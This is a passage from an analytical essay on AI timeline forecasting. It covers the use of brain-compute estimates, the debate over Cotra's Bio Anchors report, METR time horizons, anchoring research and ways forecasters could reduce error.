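But spreading probabilities out doesn't have to move them later. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away is extremely spread out, yet it implies something like 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which few people would call modest. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the dialogue, pointed out that one can also move some of the probability that Cotra puts around 2050 to the next few years, which makes the forecast both less certain and earlier.

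Yudkowsky also found it suspicious that the report's median was 30 years away. He cited a half-joking law, credited to the writer Charles Platt, that people always predict strong AI in about 30 years. Karnofsky objected that collected forecasts fit the law only loosely and that his own median was 40 years. A reader who fitted a line to the data agreed that the match was poor. When the reader removed predictions later than 2100, a choice they called arbitrary, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years away.

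Even a perfect fit would prove little, because if AGI arrives in the 2030s, people who said "a few decades" in the 1990s and 2000s were roughly right. Karnofsky makes this point about Moravec, whose prediction he calls impressive for its time. But he uses Yudkowsky's date of 2010 for strong AI, which he extends to 2020. Moravec gave 2010 as a date for hardware, so the praise and the criticism are equally misplaced.

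### The argument in 2026

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He accuses Open Philanthropy and its allies of reaching late dates through bad reasoning, letting those dates guide their funding, and promoting them over better ones. He asks readers to check his account before he writes it up at length.

In February 2026, Scott Alexander partly defended Cotra in Astral Codex Ten. He thinks her method held up well apart from the error about algorithmic progress. He argues that the strange anchors hardly mattered because the highest and lowest cancelled out. Removing every anchor except the one for a brain-sized model trained on tasks of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He leaves open whether this was the method working as intended or just good luck.

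Yudkowsky's defenders replied that averaging can't make estimates reliable if they have no sound basis. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing and make independent errors. If you multiply five rough guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about five, which is often good enough. If one of the guesses has no connection with the answer, the other four can't correct for it.

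They gave the evolution anchor as an example. Nearly all of its computation happened in nematodes, tiny worms whose nerve cells had very little to do with how humans became intelligent. Including that computation is harmless in an upper limit, which can be higher than necessary. But Cotra also gave the anchor a share of the probability in her forecast, and counting the worms there needs a better justification. Her defenders can say that the share was small. It is reassuring that the final date barely depends on the worms, but that doesn't justify including them.

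The two sides also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's predicted change of method had arrived. Alexander counts only two breaks in the trends since the start of deep learning. The first came around 2010, when training runs began growing much faster, and Cotra already knew about it. The second came around 2024, when developers began to let models do far more computation while answering a question. Alexander finds the second break interesting but too small to be the new paradigm he took Yudkowsky to expect.

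Yudkowsky's defenders thought that using more computation when a model runs was just the kind of change he had meant, since Cotra's budget covers only training. Others replied that this extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can replace only a limited amount of training.

The 2021 text gives the defenders some support. In it, Yudkowsky says that a fairly small change within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation if it cut costs much faster than she assumed. His example is mixture-of-experts, a sparse design. He didn't expect much to come of it, but it has since become a standard way to build large models. So AI started to consume computation in new ways, as he said it would, although he was wrong about which ways were promising. Alexander is also right that forecasters could still describe most of the progress as growth in effective compute.

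Alexander credits Yudkowsky with a good argument that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would get tired of waiting and find something better. Alexander thinks the first possibility now looks more likely. But Yudkowsky's forecast is hard to score because he declined to name a median in 2021, saying only that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten, he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

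### What survives the criticism

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against using a brain figure to find a date. Several other uses come through it almost untouched.

A brain figure gives an amount of compute that is probably enough in principle. If Carlsmith is right that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, then there is probably a program that would let a machine of that speed do what a person does. Yudkowsky thinks even less would be enough. The program may be very hard to find, and the figure doesn't include the resources needed to find it.

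**Claims of physical impossibility fail.** The brain is a counterexample to the claim that no machine of reasonable size and power could ever match a person, since it weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on 20 watts. This argument doesn't require an estimate in FLOP/s, but judging the narrower claim that today's computers are too slow does. That claim looks wrong if matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, which a single AI chip can reach, and would be right if it takes 10^25, the figure for simulating the brain's chemistry in detail.

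A brain figure can also give **a rough count of how many human-level systems a stock of chips could run**, if such systems existed. The count is the chips' total FLOP/s divided by the brain figure. The table uses chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP/s. Its last column gives the count for a training cluster that performs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4, in 100 days. Such a cluster needs about 58,000 of these chips running at full speed.

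| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Systems per chip | Systems on a million chips | Systems on the training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 100 | 100 million | 5.8 million |
| 10^15 | 1 | 1 million | 58,000 |
| 10^18 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 58 |

A million chips would add the equivalent of a large country's workforce under the lowest brain figure, but only enough workers to staff a medium-sized company if the figure is an exaflop. The brain figure is the most important number behind such a count, so a count quoted without it is incomplete.

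The count assumes that somebody has written or trained a program that needs no more computation than the brain figure. It also assumes that the chips always run at top speed. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data might reach a third of that speed, which would divide every entry by three. Each system also needs memory. Identical copies can share one stored model, but a hundred copies on one chip would still need memory for each copy's work in progress.

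Working hours, by contrast, raise the count. A chip can run for all 168 hours of the week, so at human speed it does the work of about four people with 40-hour weeks. Multiplying by four gives the equivalent number of human workers, but whether that is also the number of minds depends on whether the systems are conscious, which counting operations can't settle.

Forecasters also need the brain figure only until the first human-level system exists. After that, its owners can measure how much computation it uses. This is already possible for weaker systems such as GPT-3, which couldn't do most people's jobs. GPT-3 takes 3.5 × 10^11 operations per token, so at ten tokens a second it needs 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and one of these chips could in theory run nearly 300 copies.

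### What forecasters measure instead

The AI Futures Project no longer bases its compute requirement on the brain. It estimates how much effective compute developers need from AI systems' time horizons, how much those systems speed up coding, and how much revenue they earn. Like Crox, its forecasters still extend a trend in effective compute, but they tie that trend to the performance of AI systems.

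METR's time horizon is usually the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to choose how long a horizon the predicted capability would require. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team guessed that AI that could seriously speed up its own improvement would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months, and he warns that the number on METR's graph might turn out quite different.

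METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. Three working weeks is about 120 hours, and three working months is about 500. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from exactly 16 hours and doubling every four months, horizons would reach three working weeks in about a year, in spring 2027, and three working months in about 20 months, in late 2027. If they doubled every seven months, as they did on average between 2019 and 2025, they would reach those lengths in late 2027 and early 2029.

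METR's caveats make these dates uncertain. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The AI Futures team's thresholds are about 7 to 30 times longer than that, so METR would need much longer tasks to tell whether a system had reached them. METR also changed its modelling assumptions in March 2026, and its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. At four months per doubling, an error of that size moves a date by only about six weeks. The failure rate matters more, because a system with a 50% horizon of three weeks still fails half of its three-week tasks.

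Coding speed-up is closer to what forecasters want to know, because a model of AI improving itself needs to include how much faster research goes. But writing code is only part of research. If AI makes the coding half of a project ten times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project takes 55% as long, which is less than a twofold speed-up. Revenue is useful because customers pay with their own money and have no reason to overrate a system. But it also depends on prices, competition and fashion, and a product that helps millions of people a little can earn more than one that could replace a few thousand scientists.

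Forecasters can update all three measures every few months, whereas neuroscientists may need decades to get better evidence about the brain. Forecasters still have to use judgement to set the threshold. Nobody knows whether a horizon of three months is enough to automate research, just as Cotra didn't know how long her training examples had to be. But if METR or someone else builds long enough tasks, people will be able to see whether a system with that horizon can do the research.

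## Does a brain figure distort forecasts and plans?

People have misused brain figures in several documented ways, usually by quoting one number without its range or by assuming that a computer that reaches the figure is human-level. There is less evidence that brain figures bias forecasters without their noticing. The damage a wrong figure can do depends heavily on how fast computing power is growing.

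### How far does the figure move the date?

Suppose two forecasters agree about everything except the brain figure. The gap between their dates is:

Shift in years = log(higher figure ÷ lower figure) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The top of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is 10,000 times the bottom, and the table shows how many years separate the dates for the two ends. Yearly growth is the factor by which available computing power increases each year. The slowest rate is roughly the growth in how much computing a dollar buys if the price halves every two years. The other two are the recent growth rates of training compute and effective compute that Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI.

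| Yearly growth | Shift in a forecast of when a machine can run the system | Shift in a forecast of when developers can train it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 27 years | 49 years |
| 3.6 times | 7 years | 13 years |
| 10.7 times | 4 years | 7 years |

In Cotra's Bio Anchors model, a tenfold higher brain figure raises the training compute 63-fold, so every shift in the last column is 1.8 times as long.

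Changing the brain figure shifts the forecast date less when computing power grows faster. A tenfold increase takes almost seven years if computing power grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, but slightly less than one year if it grows by a factor of 10.7.

An error in the growth rate affects forecasts differently, because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait. If developers need ten million times more effective compute than they have, they will wait 17 years if it grows 2.6 times a year, about the rate Cotra assumed, but only seven if it grows 10.7 times a year. The brain figure would have to be wrong by a factor of about 14,000 to cause a ten-year error at Cotra's rate.

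The brain figure could become important again if spending on AI levels off and better methods get harder to find. Growth might then fall back towards 1.4 times a year, and every tenfold disagreement about the training budget would shift forecasts by about seven years.

### The anchoring effect

The formula applies to forecasters who put a brain figure into a calculation. Anchoring could also sway forecasters who never decided to use one.

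In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune numbered 0 to 100, which they had fixed to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

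In 2014, Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Before estimating Chicago's population, some participants read that it was more than 200,000 and others that it was fewer than 5 million. All four questions produced large effects. These anchors were less arbitrary than the wheel's numbers, though, since a reader might reasonably suspect that somebody chose "5 million" for a reason.

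Expertise offers only limited protection against anchoring. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, inspect a house and read an information packet in which the asking price varied. The difference between the agents' valuations was about 41% of the difference between the asking prices, compared with 48% for business students. Most of the agents denied that the asking price had influenced them.

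Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns AI forecasters different brain figures and compares the dates they predict. Such an experiment would be easy to run, but until someone runs it, the size of the effect is a guess. Forecasters get much less feedback than estate agents, which might make them more suggestible, but many also know that published brain figures vary enormously.

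It is also unclear how much a brain figure *should* change someone's forecast. In the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter argues that someone with only vague opinions can reasonably change them a lot after reading the best available model, even a wild one. Another replies that if the model is really that wild, people could have come up with a similar one for any date, so its existence is little evidence about which date is right. The two ended up closer, since the first commenter thought Bio Anchors had a medium chance of being a good general framework. But a forecaster who gives the model little credit and still drifts towards its date is anchoring in the psychologists' sense.

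### What wording does to researchers' dates

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers provide indirect evidence of how easily forecast dates change. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants say when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others say when they expect "full automation of labor", which concerns every occupation.

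| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2116 | 55 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The task dates for 2016 and 2022 are the combined forecasts in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The occupation date for 2016 comes from a median answer of "100 years" in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The other occupation dates up to 2023 come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). Language models largely drafted this review, which is from the policy research organisation RAND, and people checked it. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

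The answers put the automation of every occupation later than machines that can do every task better and more cheaply. This is inconsistent, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But Portfolio describes the question as asking when every occupation *could* be automated, and AI Impacts calls the two milestones "conceptually similar". According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the latest survey don't know why the gap is so large, although they think definitions and wording may explain part of it.

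Sarma and colleagues report that changing how the question is framed can move the date by 10 to 15 years, even with a single definition. Answers on some subjects are less sensitive to framing. In the 2024 survey, a general question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power got an average answer of 18.3%, and three versions of the question together averaged 18.2%.

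The difference suggests that many researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked, which probably makes them easier to sway. None of this measures anchoring on a brain figure, because the difference comes from the milestone and not from a number that participants saw beforehand. The 56-year gap is also about twice the shift that Carlsmith's full range produces in a forecast of running costs at the slowest growth rate.

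The 2024 survey has its own weaknesses. About one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of those respondents. The organisers think the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The answers also date from December 2024, almost two years before the results came out.

### Treating parity as arrival

The simplest misuse of a brain figure is to assume that human-level AI will appear when computers reach that figure. Moravec and Kurzweil mostly avoided this mistake by giving later dates for AI than for hardware. Dan Clemmensen came closer to making it when he called the rest "merely" a matter of programming, and later readers treated Moravec's 2010 date for hardware as a date for AI. So the mistake was more common among people who discussed the forecasts than among those who made them.

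Parity would also come well before any effect on society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when common products use it, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The delay for AI may be much shorter because software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

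Bio Anchors mixes these stages, because Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth but calculated when developers could afford to train it. If adoption takes a long time, her date is too early for the milestone she named. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post defends her on similar grounds. They think a median around 2050 is still reasonable for AI that transforms the economy, and put their own at about 2045. Many people who call her forecast a failure are comparing it with dates for AGI, which could arrive years before the economy changes that much.

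### Quoting one number for a range

Madhavan's exaflop brain and the encyclopaedia entry on exascale computing are the clearest examples of reducing a range to a single number, because readers can compare both with the estimates they cite. A forecaster who uses 10^18 FLOP/s instead of 10^15 will expect affordable hardware about 20 years later if computing power grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, but only about three years later if it grows by a factor of 10.7.

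Readers also reduce forecasts to a single number. Cotra's probabilities ran from 10% by 2031 to almost 80% by 2100, but Yudkowsky deliberately summarises her report as a median of 30 years. He thinks the small probability of an early date didn't make up for the effect of the late median. He compares Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces, while others are trying to fill the lifeboats, that there is a 10% chance of it going down within the week.

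Karnofsky replied that a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 had felt like plenty of reason to act urgently. Both men may be right, since the forecasters could plan around the early dates while other readers remembered the median.

This can also happen to forecasts that don't use a brain figure. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has a year in its title, although a member of the team says it was "obviously not a confident prediction" of AGI in 2027. The team voted on several titles, and one author now thinks that only one of his three favourites, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, would have been better than *AI 2027*. It was the only one of the three without a year.

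### The neglected input

Open Philanthropy devoted a long report to the brain figure, while Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, and that rate became her largest error. This looks like a clear case of a brain figure drawing attention away from a more important number.

However, the brain figure did deserve attention in 2020, but the growth rate deserved similar care and nobody gave it that. At the growth rate Cotra assumed, moving from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other shifts the training date by 17 years, which is more than her mistake about algorithmic progress shifted it in the medium-horizon calculation. The brain figure matters less now partly because growth turned out to be so fast.

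The biology may have distracted Cotra's critics more than it distracted Cotra. According to Astral Codex Ten, many of them attacked the stranger anchors, such as the one based on evolution, even though these hardly affected the final date. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued instead that the whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips getting denser and cheaper, would continue. He also noted in passing that Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". That passing criticism has held up better than his main objection.

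It is hard to prove that the brain figure caused the neglect. A forecaster who didn't use a brain figure could also have relied on a single paper for algorithmic progress, because there was little other research on it. Cotra knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure it.

### Building to the measure

When a company or research programme makes a brain figure its target, its engineers may reach the number without getting any closer to the brain's abilities. Cerebras and the BaGuaLu team showed that their machines had room for a brain-sized model, but they did not show that such a model would perform well.

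Brain-sized targets seem to have distorted publicity more than engineering. They probably did the chip makers little harm. Cerebras's customers trained models of ordinary size, and Graphcore's plans failed for several reasons that had little to do with neuroscience. The Human Brain Project cost far more, but its critics objected to simulating a whole brain so early, and a different estimate of the brain's speed would not have satisfied them. The American exascale programme never depended on a brain figure.

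Governments could repeat the mistake with other measures of input. Sarma and colleagues discuss defining AGI by the amount of computation used in training. Officials can check such a threshold more easily than an ability, but developers can get around it, for instance by staying just below the limit. The same amount of computation can also produce very different systems.

Measuring ability directly doesn't remove the problem, because developers can also train for a test. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because models reach the top scores or their training data turns out to include the questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend adding new questions to tests every month and keeping others secret.

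### Did Open Philanthropy's expectations shape the result?

Yudkowsky claims that Bio Anchors reached a late date because Open Philanthropy found a late date comfortable. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he recalls staff telling him that the views represented in Cotra's report would decide whether his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, received funding. He thinks the funder selected people with acceptable opinions and that researchers knew without being told which conclusions would please it, but he doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

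People who had worked with Open Philanthropy disagreed about much of this. One accepted that "30 years" was a fair summary of the organisation's view in 2020, but remembered asking a staff member for an opinion and getting no answer, because the staff member didn't want grantees to copy it. Open Philanthropy also published differing forecasts. A report based on general rules for predicting new technologies put AGI considerably later than Cotra did, and Davidson's report put it earlier than she did.

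An engineer who worked on Davidson's report says that the basic model existed by December 2021 and an almost final version was ready well before ChatGPT's release. The report came out two months after ChatGPT, which could suggest that Open Philanthropy waited until forecasting early dates was respectable.

Karnofsky says he spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the organisation should do if AGI were ten, five or three years away. Another respondent believes that most of its AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios where AGI arrives sooner and poses more risk than Yudkowsky describes, because staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios.

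These replies are better evidence about grants than about Cotra's numbers, because a funder can prepare for early AI and still prefer a report with a late median. Yudkowsky and his critics in the discussion both rely mostly on memory, and one recollection supports him. A commenter describes a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy said they took early dates seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential, to avoid drawing others into developing AI. If this account is accurate, people's public statements tended to suggest later dates than some of them believed.

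Cotra's adjustments fit Yudkowsky's account, but they also fit ordinary caution. She assumed that an AI model would need ten times the brain's computation, raised the lifetime anchor from 10^24 FLOP to a median of 10^28, and assumed slower algorithmic progress than the rate in her main source. All three choices make the forecast date later. However, she gave a reason for each, and she made a bold spending forecast of a billion-dollar training run by 2025.

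Yudkowsky gave another example of forecasters pleasing a funder. In a study of AI risk, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) gave much later dates than AI specialists. But their answers were also far from Open Philanthropy's. In 2022 they expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. A commenter argued that if they had wanted to please the organisation, they would have moved towards Cotra's estimate of a billion dollars. Yudkowsky answered that a cautious institution may secretly prefer critics who are even more cautious, but conceded that the superforecasters might just have been bad at predicting AI.

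Yudkowsky's strongest point is that the same method can give 2030 or 2050, depending on the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, went through Cotra's spreadsheet around the time it came out, replaced the inputs he disagreed with, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people don't admit that they start with an intuition and look for inputs to match. Kokotajlo agreed that people generally fit models to their intuitions, but he thought that working with this model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round, though he found it hard to be sure. A model this flexible can't prevent pressure from a funder, or the author's own expectations, from influencing the forecast.

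### Too early or too late?

Critics say Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts were too early and Cotra's was too late, so using a brain figure doesn't consistently make forecasts early or late. The direction of the error depends mainly on what the forecaster leaves out. A forecaster who compares only the speed of a computer with the brain's leaves out training, data and software, and so predicts a date that is too early. One who calculates a training budget but assumes that methods improve slowly predicts a date that is too late.

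Anchoring wouldn't always shift forecasts in the same direction either. A high brain figure should pull a forecaster towards a later date than they would otherwise have given, and a low one towards an earlier date. The popular exaflop figure is 100,000 times Moravec's 10^13.

Forecasters who used no brain figure predicted even later dates than Cotra. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2020 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put AGI at about 2070, although the site's definition of AGI is less demanding than many others. By early 2026 their median was about 2033. AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave 2059 for machines that can do every task. The comparison is rough because the milestones differ, but it makes the brain figure hard to blame for Cotra's late date. Most people expected AI to take a long time, and her model led some of them, including Kokotajlo, to expect it sooner.

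Cotra's forecast could also still turn out to be more accurate than its rivals. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared the dates that Cotra's and Yudkowsky's past statements implied for AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself. The commenter concluded that Yudkowsky would be closer if such AI arrives before 2037 and Cotra if it arrives later, and gave about a 55% chance that it arrives by then. The comparison treats two of Yudkowsky's half-joking remarks as a forecast for 2028 to 2030. He disputes this and says his real position was that nobody knew.

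### What could forecasters do about it?

Marius Hobbhahn's criticism of Bio Anchors suggests a remedy, which is to give every important input a probability distribution. In the earlier example, developers need ten million times more effective compute. If it grows 2.6-fold every year, they wait 17 years. A forecaster who considers annual growth of 1.8-fold, 2.6-fold, 5-fold and 10-fold equally likely gets waits of 27, 17, 10 and 7 years, each with a 25% chance.

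Ranges help only if they are wide enough. The studies Cotra cited found that the computation needed for a task halved every 13 to 36 months, which means methods improved by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9 a year. Epoch AI later estimated a factor of 3 a year. To include that estimate, Cotra's range would have had to go beyond all of her evidence and allow for faster progress than anyone had measured at the time.

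Astral Codex Ten suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis, which changes each input across its plausible range and records how far the date moves, might have identified the crucial inputs. At Cotra's growth rate, raising the brain figure from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s delays the training date by almost nine years. Doubling the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, from 1.4 to 2.8, brings it forward by about seven years in the same example. The two inputs would have had nearly equal effects, which would have been a good reason to give algorithmic progress a long report too.

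Checking forecasts against what happens has better evidence behind it. John Crox found the error in Davidson's growth rates with only five years of data, long before anyone could say whether the predicted date was right. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who commissioned forecasts of AI test scores, says that almost everyone underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition problems. The better forecasters adjusted quickly, and most of their later predictions were well calibrated. Sarma and colleagues want such checks to come from people outside the organisations whose future is at stake.

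Forecasters could also write down a date before they look at a brain figure or a colleague's model. They could then see how much it changed their forecast and ask whether the argument justified the change. A related technique is to think of reasons why a suggested number might be wrong. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer showed in 2000 that car experts who did this were less influenced by a suggested price. Nobody seems to have tried either method on AI forecasters.

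A private estimate is more convincing if its author can't change it later. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post wished that people with confidential views would publish a hash of them, which is a short code computed from a text. If the text is well prepared, nobody can learn anything useful about it from the code, but once the author releases the text, anyone can use the code to check that it is unchanged. The speakers at the 2018 talk could have recorded their early dates this way without encouraging anyone to build AI.

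Forecasters could also test whether biology is a good guide in general. Bio Anchors relies partly on an eight-page comparison of natural and human-made things, which suggests that human designs lag behind nature's by similar amounts in different fields. The commenter who defended the model finds that evidence fragile. He wants more examples, clear rules for choosing what to measure, and the same comparison repeated for the technology of 1950 and 2000. If the gap between nature and engineering varied widely between fields, a brain figure would deserve much less weight in a forecast, however accurately neuroscientists had measured the brain.
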